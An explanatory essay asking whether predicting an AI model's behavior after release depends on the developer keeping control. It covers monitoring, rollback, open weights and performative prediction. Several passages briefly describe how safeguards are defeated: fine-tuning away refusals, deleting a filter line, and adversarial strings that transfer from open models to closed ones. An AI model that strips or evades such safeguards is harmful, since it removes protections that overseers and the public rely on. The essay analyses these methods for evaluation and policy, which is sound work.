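# Does predicting an AI system's future behavior require continued control over it?

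## Testing a model before release, and what the tester can do afterwards

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and other AI assistants, test each new model before releasing it, and outside organizations often test it too. The testers use the results to predict how the model will behave after release, such as whether it can help an amateur write a computer virus and how often it will agree to. Such a prediction is a forecast, and whoever tests the model and makes the forecast is the evaluator.

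After testing a model, some developers keep it on their own servers, where they can monitor its use, change it and switch it off. Others publish it for anyone to download and give up those powers. Anyone who relies on a pre-release test, such as a regulator, a customer or the developer's board, therefore needs to know how much the resulting prediction depends on powers the developer may not keep.

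### The model and the system around it

A language model consists almost entirely of numbers, called weights. A fairly short program takes in some text and uses the weights to compute how likely each possible next word is. It chooses a word and repeats the step until it has written a reply. Training sets the weights. The largest version of GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI built in 2019, had about 1.5 billion of them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Anyone with a copy of the weights and big enough computers can run the model.

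A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. People often loosely call such models "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for releases that include the training data and code, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the formal definition requires.

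Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It changes the weights, so the result is strictly a different model derived from the original. Developers fine-tune models to hold a conversation and refuse certain requests, and businesses fine-tune them to suit their trade. Someone else can use fine-tuning to remove the refusals.

A model by itself only produces text. To let it take actions, programmers wrap it in a scaffold of instructions, tools, a memory, and a loop that feeds the results of each action back to the model. Journalists tend to call this a harness. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Peter Hall reports the view of Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, that much of the danger lies in the scaffold. An agent that can open files and run code can act on the answer to a dangerous question, even if it has the same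 weights as a chatbot that can only give the answer.

Safeguards, meaning anything that limits harmful output, are also in more than one place. Trained refusals are in the weights, while a filter that reads incoming requests and blocks suspicious ones is separate software on the provider's machines. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says developers now combine several kinds of safeguards because each one fails fairly often. It reports that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A person who downloads the weights gets the refusals but doesn't have to run any filter. The research agenda *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes external safeguards on open-weight models as trivial to disable.

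### What happens before release

In a pre-release test, the evaluator gives a finished or nearly finished model many questions and tasks and scores the results. Some evaluators test for dangerous capabilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the usual subjects as help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, persuasion, and self-replication. Other testers, known as red-teamers, attack the safeguards and try to get the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The results then inform decisions about security and deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy with capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one is supposed to get stronger security and tighter deployment controls.

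The developers do much of this testing themselves. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by the research nonprofit METR, names the main outside evaluators at the time as the UK government's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and METR itself. The essay criticizes the emphasis on testing just before release. METR argues that a powerful model can do harm before it has any customers: thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, or the model may pursue unintended goals while its developer uses it internally. Crash tests suit cars, by contrast, because the main danger is to the buyer. METR still considers pre-release tests probably necessary, but wants developers to test earlier and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it.

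A test score also applies only to the system the evaluator tested. If the evaluator used the provider's ordinary interface, that system included the provider's instructions and filters as well as the model's weights. Once the developer publishes the weights, other people will run them without those instructions and filters, so the score no longer describes what they are running, even if they have not changed the weights.

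### Three powers after release

Monitoring means observing how people use a released model and what the model does. Rollback means returning users to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, or withdrawing the model altogether. Update authority is the power to change a released model, its instructions or its safeguards. An outside evaluator normally has none of the three and depends on the developer to use them.

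According to Toh and Jain, a host can watch usage, spot anomalies and investigate abuse. It can also cut off a user, discontinue the model, tighten rate limits and improve the safeguards. Anthropic, for example, screens requests to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work and can close the accounts behind them, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Which of these measures remain available depends on how the model was released.

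| Arrangement | Monitoring | Rollback | Update authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Yes. All use passes through the provider's servers | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, over weights, instructions and filters |
| Hosted model that customers may fine-tune | Yes, including the data customers train on | Yes, for the original and for each derivative | Partial. New filters cover every derivative, but a repair to the original weights does not reach derivatives that customers have already made |
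| Open-weight model | No view of downloaded copies, only of what people show in public | No. The developer can take down the files, but the copies remain | No. The developer can publish a better version, and holders can ignore it |
| Stolen weights | No. The developer may not know that the copy exists | No. Switching off the hosted version leaves the stolen copy running | No |

Customer fine-tuning on a hosted model is unusual because the provider keeps nearly all its control, yet the pre-release test still goes partly out of date, since no evaluator saw the customer's modified weights before release. The provider can vet the training data. Researchers have removed a model's refusals through a fine-tuning interface, but Toh and Jain point out that the provider can detect a customer doing this and revoke access.

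If a model's weights are open, a company that downloads it and serves it to its own customers can monitor, roll back and update that copy. The original developer has no say in this and usually doesn't know about it. Few people own the hardware to run a model with trillions of weights, which limits how many can do this. Developers could also try to keep some control over downloaded copies through licence keys that expire, or encrypted weights that work only with a secret key. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) surveyed these methods and judged that they would be hard to make work, because the software runs on somebody else's computer.

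Theft differs from publication mainly in what the developer knows. METR notes that training a model is harder to undo than releasing it on a server. A company can end the risk from its users by taking the model offline, but somebody can steal the weights as long as they exist.

### From GPT-2 to the release gradient

What a developer should keep became a serious question with GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains the fear that the model could be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. It called this staged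 release, and wanted to learn from each smaller model before deciding about the next. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied, among other things, how readily people believe machine-written text and whether software can still detect it after someone has fine-tuned the model.

This was a kind of forecasting that used evidence from small models in place of evidence from large ones. Monitoring was limited because OpenAI could not see what people did with their copies, so its staff watched websites and anonymous forums. They found people discussing misuse, though less by mid-May, and little evidence that anyone was carrying it out. They also admitted that this method would probably miss a government or a competent criminal group. Delaying release could restrict access only temporarily. By November, students at Brown University had published a similar model, and Solaiman and colleagues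 conceded that motivated people could reproduce the work whether or not OpenAI released it.

Each stage was also irreversible, which is the problem Shevlane's chapter starts from. A model's weights are both a tool and information that people can copy and pass on. Under structured access, the developer lets people use the tool but keeps the weights. In the early example of GPT-3, users sent their text to OpenAI's servers and got text back. OpenAI sorted uses into permitted, forbidden and case-by-case, watched for violations, and could change the rules later. Shevlane does not count GPT-2's release as structured access, because people who had the smaller models could do anything they liked with them.

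Shevlane cares about revocation because nobody can take back information once it is out, and a technology's effects are hard to predict beforehand and may change as other technologies and users come along. Control therefore offers protection when a forecast turns out wrong, but it does not follow that control makes the forecast more accurate. People who argue about open weights often confuse these two claims.

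Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. More open levels make it easier for outsiders to audit and study a model but harder for the developer to contain the risks. Closed release also concentrates power in a few rich companies, which Solaiman treats as a serious drawback. A model does not always stay at the level its developer chose. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked twelve days into the hosted phase.

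### Hosted and open-weight models in late 2026

This matters because downloadable models are only a few months behind the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models' scores on a common index and measures how much earlier a publicly available hosted model first matched each open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have had models this good in private for longer.

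Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index. For cyber capabilities, which account for much of the worry about misuse, Barry found a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in July (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months where the test data were public and eight to ten where they were private, so the smaller figures may slightly understate the gap. Even if the gap is ten months, a developer that keeps full control over its own model can expect an open model of similar strength, over which nobody has that control, within a year. People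 also use open models heavily. Hall cites a count for August 2026 in which seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

Sometimes a company offers the same model both on its own servers and as downloadable weights. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, people could use it only through the company's website and API, but the company promised to release the weights by July 27. Suppose an evaluator had tested such a model just before the announcement and forecast that it would refuse 99 out of 100 requests for help with breaking into a computer. One copy stays on the company's servers, and a stranger downloads another on the day the weights are released. At that moment the two copies have identical weights, so the test is equally good evidence about both.

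Half a year later, the company has logs of what its hosted copy did, and it may have changed that copy several times. If the stranger left the downloaded copy alone, it still has the weights the evaluator tested, but neither the evaluator nor the company can tell whether the stranger changed it. For which copy is the forecast of 99 refusals in 100 still a good guide, and how much does the answer depend on which powers the company kept?

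## What a forecast of model behavior claims

An evaluator who forecasts that a model will refuse 99 out of 100 requests for help with breaking into a computer has left out most of the forecast. Which requests, and from whom? Does the provider's filter read them first? Does the figure cover the first week after release or the first year? With the gaps filled in, the forecast is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one thing given that certain others hold:

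P(behavior | weights, scaffold, inputs, safeguards, intervention policy, time span)

The bar means "given". The weights identify the model, and the inputs are the requests people will send it. The scaffold, which is the software that runs the model, matters even for a simple refusal. If a program repeats a request after every refusal, and the model has an independent 1% chance of complying each time, the program has a 63% chance of getting an answer within 100 tries. Safeguards here are mainly filters, since trained refusals are part of the weights. The intervention policy is what the controller will do, and how fast, if the model misbehaves after release. A company might close an account after three blocked requests, or withdraw a model within two days of a serious incident, but it can't have such a policy for a copy someone has downloaded.

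A forecast must also define the behavior it predicts. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) counted an answer as a failure unless the judge labeled it both safe and coherent, so gibberish counted along with harmful instructions. This definition suits a company that wants a dependable product, but it overstates the failure rate for someone concerned only with harm.

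A hosted copy and a downloaded copy of a model may have the same weights but differ in every other part of the system, so one test can support quite different forecasts for the two copies.

### Capability, propensity and incident counts

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get its best performance, and propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. To forecast a capability, such as whether a model could write a working computer virus, the evaluator picks the most effective inputs and tries to get around refusals. The result depends on the weights and the scaffold. It also depends on the time span, to the extent that people keep improving scaffolds. It doesn't depend on what ordinary users ask. It doesn't depend on the intervention policy either, because withdrawing a model stops people from using a capability but doesn't remove it from the weights. Some evaluators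 also estimate an upper bound, the worst that anyone could get out of the model, even by modifying it.

A propensity forecast, such as how often the model will agree to write the virus, depends heavily on the inputs and the safeguards. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. For a capability they used a standard formula from the theory of school and psychological tests:

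P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success, but too much or too little of a propensity can. For propensities, each task therefore has a lower and an upper limit, and the formula multiplies a rising curve by a falling one so that success is likely only between the limits.

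Their example is a model that likes red and has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight liking for red is enough to make it choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking is. Because the same slight liking causes an error in one task and not in the other, an evaluator can't apply an error rate from one set of inputs to another without knowing what the new tasks demand. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted the propensities of models from six families in both directions and used one set of tasks to predict behavior on others. Capability and propensity together predicted behavior better than either alone.

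Capability scores are a poor substitute for propensity tests. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models dangerous tools, pressured them to use the tools, and found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its inclination to behave safely.

A forecast of incident counts needs everything behind the bar, plus the volume of use. Broadwater multiplies the number of queries by the probability of failure per query. That probability is hard to get from ordinary tests, which usually put each question to the model only once or a few times. Broadwater took about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark and first tested several models with three answers per prompt at a temperature of zero. (Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word.) Broadwater then sampled many more answers per prompt, at temperatures up to 0.8. Models with similar scores on the short test had substantially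 different failure rates on the long one. So a provider that raises the temperature after the test has changed the system, even if the weights and the filter stay the same.

For a very severe behavior, people want to know whether it will happen at all. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing the behavior, the chance of at least one occurrence in n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a behavior on each query, there is a 63% chance that the behavior will occur at least once in a million queries, and it is nearly certain to occur within a month at a million queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate such risks from tests far smaller than the deployment. They measured how likely each test query was to produce the behavior, fitted a line to how risk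 rises among the ten riskiest queries, and extended the line to estimate the risk at larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

They assumed, however, that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each model by the probability that its reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models. This can happen when real users send a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, which extrapolating from the test set won't reveal. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which forecast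 how often ChatGPT would misbehave and then measured it, likewise describes its forecasts as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution".

### Risk without treatment, with it, and until it begins

Medical statisticians faced the problem of intervention long before AI developers did, because they predict what will happen to patients from the records of earlier patients, some of whom doctors treated along the way. QRISK3, for example, calculates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. Its developers used records of people who were not taking statins at the start and ignored whether they began taking them later. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) points out that the result is the risk for a population in which some people will get statins. A doctor who takes it for the risk without statins will underestimate that risk and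 may treat too few patients. *Invited Commentary* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) calls these later starts of treatment "treatment drop-in". It is the same mistake to treat the failure rate in a hosted model's logs as a property of its weights, because the provider was filtering content and banning users while the logs were collected.

Van Geloven and colleagues separate several meanings of "risk" and illustrate them with data on 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis. The event being predicted is death within ten years, and the treatment is a kidney transplant. The figures below are for a 50-year-old on hemodialysis.

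| Reading | Risk for the patient | Equivalent for a released model | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody treats | 59–62% would die if surgeons did no transplants | How often would the model misbehave if nobody filtered, updated or withdrew it? | What users ask, even when they know that nobody will intervene |
| Under usual treatment | About 43% die, with transplants as available as in recent years | How often will it misbehave while the developer filters, bans and updates as usual? | The developer's practice |
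| Until treatment begins | About 34% die before they get a transplant | How much will it misbehave before the developer first steps in? | How fast the developer notices and acts |

They also give the combined risk of dying or getting a transplant, which leaves a 5% chance of being alive and still on dialysis after ten years. A developer's board might want a similar figure, such as the chance that a model gets through its first month without a serious incident or a rollback.

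A filter can cause the same confusion. Suppose people hold one million conversations a day with a model, and without a filter it gives 20 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations, or 200 a day. A filter that stops 95% of them lets 10 through. Forecasts of 200 a day and 10 a day can both be right, because the first is for the model without the filter and the second is for the model with it. If the company then publishes the weights and the same traffic moves to copies that run without the filter, the number of harmful answers rises from 10 to 200 a day, even though the model has not changed.

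Van Geloven and colleagues found that only the untreated risk remains valid in a place with a different treatment policy. The other readings become wrong once doctors treat more patients, or fewer, or treat them sooner. In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam and others describe the hidden assumption behind ordinary medical predictions: "we will keep making the same treatment decisions as we always did". For a hosted model, the forecast of 10 a day likewise assumes that the provider will keep operating the model the same way. Somebody has to keep running the filter for the forecast to hold, but the evaluator doesn't need any control.

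The untreated risk is hard to estimate in medicine because doctors can't withhold transplants for ten years to see what happens. Statisticians have to estimate it from patients who happened not to get one, which requires knowing every factor that affected both treatment and survival. The range of 59–62% comes from four ways of doing the calculation. The task is much easier for an AI evaluator, who can switch the filter off and run the test again.

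One of the medical assumptions is still a problem, because the calculation is valid only if people would behave the same way without the treatment. People who know that a downloaded model has no filter may ask it for things they would never have tried on the hosted one. Hosted users who know about the filter may disguise their requests, which would make the 95% figure wrong. Evaluators can test the model with and without the filter, but they have to guess what people will ask for.

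Forecasters often leave the reading unstated, even when the stakes are high. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review that found 16 models for predicting time to death in patients on dialysis. In five of the underlying studies, the researchers did not explain how they had handled transplants, and van Geloven and colleagues consider the resulting risk figures impossible to interpret. A refusal rate published without any mention of filters has the same problem.

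### When acting on a forecast spoils its test

Suppose an evaluator forecasts that the model without a filter will give 200 harmful answers a day, or 6,000 in its first 30 days. The developer releases it anyway, sees 200 harmful answers on each of the first two days, and then installs a fix that stops them completely. The month's total is 400, so the forecast for the month was too high by a factor of 15. Yet the forecast was exactly right while its conditions held, and the remaining 28 days are no evidence about it either way. If the developer had installed the fix before release, the count would have been zero and the forecast would not have been tested at all. Jones and colleagues intend their method to help developers patch rare failures before they occur, so the more useful their forecasts are, the fewer of them anyone can check against real incidents.

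Predictions that influence what they predict are called performative. The idea is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can take the reaction into account. Write R(ŷ) for the outcome that follows when somebody publishes the forecast ŷ. A public forecast comes true if

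ŷ = R(ŷ)

and there is always such a forecast if the outcome lies within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Suppose the developer assigns more staff when the forecast is higher, and the staff prevent one harmful answer for every two the evaluator forecasts. Then R(ŷ) = 200 − ŷ/2. A forecast of 200 harmful answers a day is wrong because it leads to only 100, while a forecast of about 133 is accurate because it leads to about 133. The accurate forecast therefore results in about 33 more harmful answers a day than the inaccurate one.

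Many release policies have a sharp threshold. A developer might install the 95% filter if the forecast is above 100 a day and otherwise do nothing. Any forecast above 100 then leads to 10 a day and any other forecast leads to 200, so no number the evaluator could publish will come true. The capability thresholds in developers' published policies are meant to work in much the same way. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that accurate prediction is always possible, however strongly predictions influence the data. However, the proof uses a statistical standard of accuracy rather than requiring one number to match one outcome. Perdomo also showed that such accurate predictions are often undesirable, as the forecast of 133 was.

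In 2020 Perdomo and several colleagues had brought the problem into machine learning. Their theory is about a statistical predictor that makes many predictions, which people then act on. Let θ stand for the predictor's settings, D(θ) for the data that the world produces once people act on it, and Risk(θ, D) for its average error on data D. In ordinary machine learning D is fixed. In performative prediction the error that matters is Risk(θ, D(θ)), in which θ appears twice. A predictor θ* is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that it itself brings about:

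θ* minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all θ

The usual way to keep a predictor up to date is to retrain it on the latest data, put it to use, collect new data and retrain again. Under certain assumptions about the error function, this settles on a single stable predictor if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the predictor, γ how sharply the error curves upward around its minimum, and β how much a change in the data shifts the slope of the error. Each round shrinks the distance from the stable point by at least the factor εβ/γ.

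The staffing example fits this theory if the error is half the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Then γ and β are both 1, ε is one half, and the condition holds. If the evaluator publishes each month's daily average as the forecast for the next month, the forecasts are 200, 100, 150, 125 and 137.5, and the distance from 133 halves every time. If the developer prevented more than one harmful answer for each one forecast, the forecasts would move further from the stable value each round until the count reached zero. A stable predictor may not be the best one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it.

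Medicine has the clearest cases of predictions that come true because acting on them causes harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical case based on realistic assumptions. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer and decides to keep it for those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner on average, so the hospital stops treating them, even though their tumors respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited now die even earlier, and the predictor separates long survivors from short ones better than before. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* contains a similar case, in which a predictor gives a patient with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't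 offer its heart-lung machine to anyone below 10%, so the patient dies, and retraining then lowers the predicted survival of similar patients.

A beneficial prediction can look wrong because people acted on it. If doctors give effective drugs to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people have one, and the predictor appears less accurate. Matthew Lenert and two colleagues warned of this in a 2019 paper, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. Akhil Vaid and colleagues later simulated the effect with data on 130,000 intensive-care admissions. According to HealthDay (2023), after retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly identifies.

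Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved a result about calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, for instance, 20% of the people to whom it gives a 20% risk have the event. Suppose doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now use a calibrated predictor to choose whom to treat. If the predictor is still calibrated afterwards, the doctors either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for people on whom the treatment has no effect. Perfect calibration after deployment would thus show that the predictor had been useless for that decision. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy "a paradoxical notion" where predictions determine interventions.

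That result concerns one decision in a simplified setting and is easy to overstate. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the view that predictions without a causal model are futile or harmful. They argue that such a prediction is meant to give a person's probability of an outcome, not to establish what an intervention would change. Their point holds for AI too. A customer choosing between two hosted models wants to know how often each will misbehave under its provider's usual care, and one customer's choice will hardly affect those rates.

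Most forecasts of dangerous AI behavior are likely to be self-defeating, since the developer will want to prevent what the evaluator predicts. A reassuring forecast can be self-fulfilling, because a developer that expects few incidents and so monitors less will record few, whatever the model does. Attackers also react to forecasts, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts adversarial attacks on a predictor as a form of performativity. A provider that publishes which requests its filter catches 95% of the time also tells attackers which requests to rephrase.

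### Forecasts and promises

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a new predictor θ into two parts. With φ for the predictor that people were using before,

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the bracket is the error on the world as it currently is, and learning normally means reducing this error. The bracket is the change in error caused by the world's reaction. A forecaster with enough influence can also reduce that part by pushing the world toward the prediction, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. For example, a video platform can predict that a visitor will watch a certain video and then make the prediction true by putting the video at the top of the page.

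An AI developer that controls a hosted model can steer in the same way. When its managers state that the model will not help with biological weapons, they are partly predicting what the weights and filters will do and partly promising that the company will act if the prediction starts to fail. Test results are evidence for the prediction, but the company will keep its promise only if it has the staff to notice a problem and is willing to withdraw a popular product.

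A record of accurate forecasts doesn't show whether they came true because of how the model was trained or because the company kept intervening. Suppose two companies each forecast at most 10 harmful answers a day, and both are right for a year. One trained its model to refuse reliably and rarely changed it afterwards. The other tightened its filter whenever the count approached 10, and blocked many harmless requests in the process. Customers of the hosted models may not care about the difference. But if both companies then publish their weights, the first company's forecast remains a reasonable guide to how unmodified copies will behave on similar requests, while the second company's record is of almost no use in predicting what its model will do without the filter.

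An outside evaluator can't control the model, so it has to forecast what the developer will do as well as what the model will do. Suppose the evaluator correctly measures 200 harmful answers a day and believes the developer's assurance that it will fix any such problem within two days. The evaluator then forecasts 400 harmful answers for the month. If the developer takes three weeks, the total is 4,200, and the entire error comes from the assumption about the developer.

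## The argument that prediction needs control

Some people who write about releasing AI models think a pre-release test hardly predicts how a model will behave after its developer gives up control of it. Their argument has three premises.

1. A forecast holds only while the running system stays close to the one the evaluator tested.
2. After release, other people change the model, its surroundings and its uses.
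3. Only someone with continuing control can prevent, notice or correct those changes.

The conclusion is that a valid forecast needs continuing control.

Toh and Jain come closest to defending the whole argument. An evaluator tests one model, A. Once A's weights are public, other people make derivatives of it by fine-tuning it, merging it with other models or compressing it, and nobody has to test these derivatives before people use them. Some would fail the test that A passed, since it costs only a few hundred dollars to remove a model's trained refusals. People then modify the derivatives, and Toh and Jain expect the gap between the tested model and the models in use to widen with each generation. Their whole proposal, under which the public could not download the most capable models, depends on this premise.

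Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue more cautiously, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, that evaluators can't assume a model that behaves safely under restricted access will still do so once anyone can download it. Users can bypass its safeguards (deleting one line of code was enough to remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter), and people with the skill and the computers can train it to have dangerous new abilities. The developer can publish a version that fixes a flaw, but anyone exploiting that flaw has good reason not to install it.

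O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) argue in *Deployment Corrections* that testing will miss some dangers, and that new tools or techniques can make a model more dangerous after release. They therefore want developers to keep the power to restrict a model or shut it down, which they acknowledge is largely impossible with open weights. Like Shevlane, they argue for control as a safeguard in case forecasts are wrong.

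### What has to stay the same

Some forecasts require the running system to stay closer to the tested one than others do. A forecast of what a model can do still holds if all of its users change, but a forecast that it will refuse certain requests fails once someone trains it to stop refusing. An evaluator can also forecast how altered versions will behave by altering the model before release and testing the result.

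The defenders of the argument accept this. Toh and Jain write that whether safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning is "the test that matters for any open-weight release". Seger and colleagues want risk assessments to consider how people might fine-tune a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that because developers can't reverse an open-weight release, what they do beforehand matters more. This advice would be pointless if tests before release could reveal nothing about derivatives. But Seger and colleagues doubt that such tests can cover everything, because later modifications may change a model's behavior in ways nobody could have tested. They also concede that evaluators can't be sure they have seen everything a closed model might do, so keeping a model unchanged doesn't make up for a poor test.

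Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) raise a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that most questions about misuse cannot be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model. Their main example is a phishing email, which may tell an employee to open a link before an urgent deadline, as many honest emails do. The harm is in the linked web page, which is never shown to the model, so the only way to ensure that the model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write any emails.

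If the harm from phishing depends on a model's surroundings as well as the model, an evaluator who tests only the model can't forecast that harm, even if nobody ever changes the weights. This supports the premise that the system must stay the same, but adds that its surroundings matter too. It also weakens the case for control, because no AI developer controls the world's email systems and web pages, so even one with full control over its model could have little influence over how much phishing succeeds.

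Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children and memorized copyrighted text, where the output is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it. A forecaster can learn a good deal from tests about what a model will write, but what people will do with that output also depends on their plans and on everyone else's defenses.

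### Who makes the changes

People do change open models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analyzed the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. One IBM model had 146 derivatives, some of them several generations removed from the original. Derivatives resembled their ancestors less with each generation, and the document describing a derivative was on average about half as long as its parent's, which leaves evaluators with less information about how a model was changed. However, the study compared models by their licenses, languages, tasks and descriptions, and did not test how they behaved.

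The same records suggest that some of the changes are predictable. Models derived from the same parent resembled one another more than they resembled the parent, so different people must have been making similar changes, often narrowing a multilingual model to English. If behavior changes in similarly regular ways, an evaluator could forecast how a typical derivative will behave without controlling any of the derivatives. That forecast would help a company choose among derivatives, but it would be of little use to someone worried about attacks, because an attacker needs only one derivative that complies with their requests.

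The premise also covers only changes made by other people, but the developer can change a model too. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that developers of closed models regularly retire them, which makes experiments hard to repeat. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running the version that evaluators tested.

### Preventing, noticing and correcting

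A developer that hosts its model can prevent other people from changing the weights, but it can't prevent changes in the conditions the model faces. Seger and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2, to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fully controlled those three models, which gave them a chance to respond, but any forecast of refusals that had not allowed for such strings was now out of date.

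Other people can also notice misuse. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between running an open model on one's own machine, on rented general-purpose computers, and through a company that specializes in hosting models. Such a company knows which models it is running, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with it. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, but this would not cover people who run models on their own machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examines technical ways to reduce and monitor the risks of open models, and says it is unclear how well they will work.

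Hosting a model doesn't guarantee that the developer will notice misuse either. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a request to find security flaws in a program may come from a criminal or from someone trying to fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless see monitoring as a real advantage of closed models, because an investigator can examine hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps an attack that has already happened, while a filter must judge each request as it arrives. They added that developers had published almost nothing about how well their monitoring worked.

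The defenders' strongest point is that nobody can recall or repair the copies of a model that strangers hold. People can still limit the damage elsewhere, for example by scanning emails and blocking known malicious sites. But losing control may be disastrous for safety and still leave forecasts accurate. Suppose an evaluator predicts that somebody will publish a version without refusals within a month of an open release, and somebody does. The forecast was right because nobody could prevent the change.

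Kapoor and colleagues ask how much harm the loss of control adds. They call this marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what people could already do with closed models, web searches or older software. Their method is to identify the threat and likely attackers, establish the existing risk and defenses, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainties. They applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In early 2024 they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The models they considered were far weaker than today's, so their judgment about software flaws in particular is out of date.

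The harm from a failed forecast depends partly on marginal risk. If a derivative gives people nothing they didn't already have, it matters little that an evaluator wrongly expected it to refuse. But Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method can't account for dangers nobody has thought of, which are a large part of why O'Brien and colleagues want developers to keep control.

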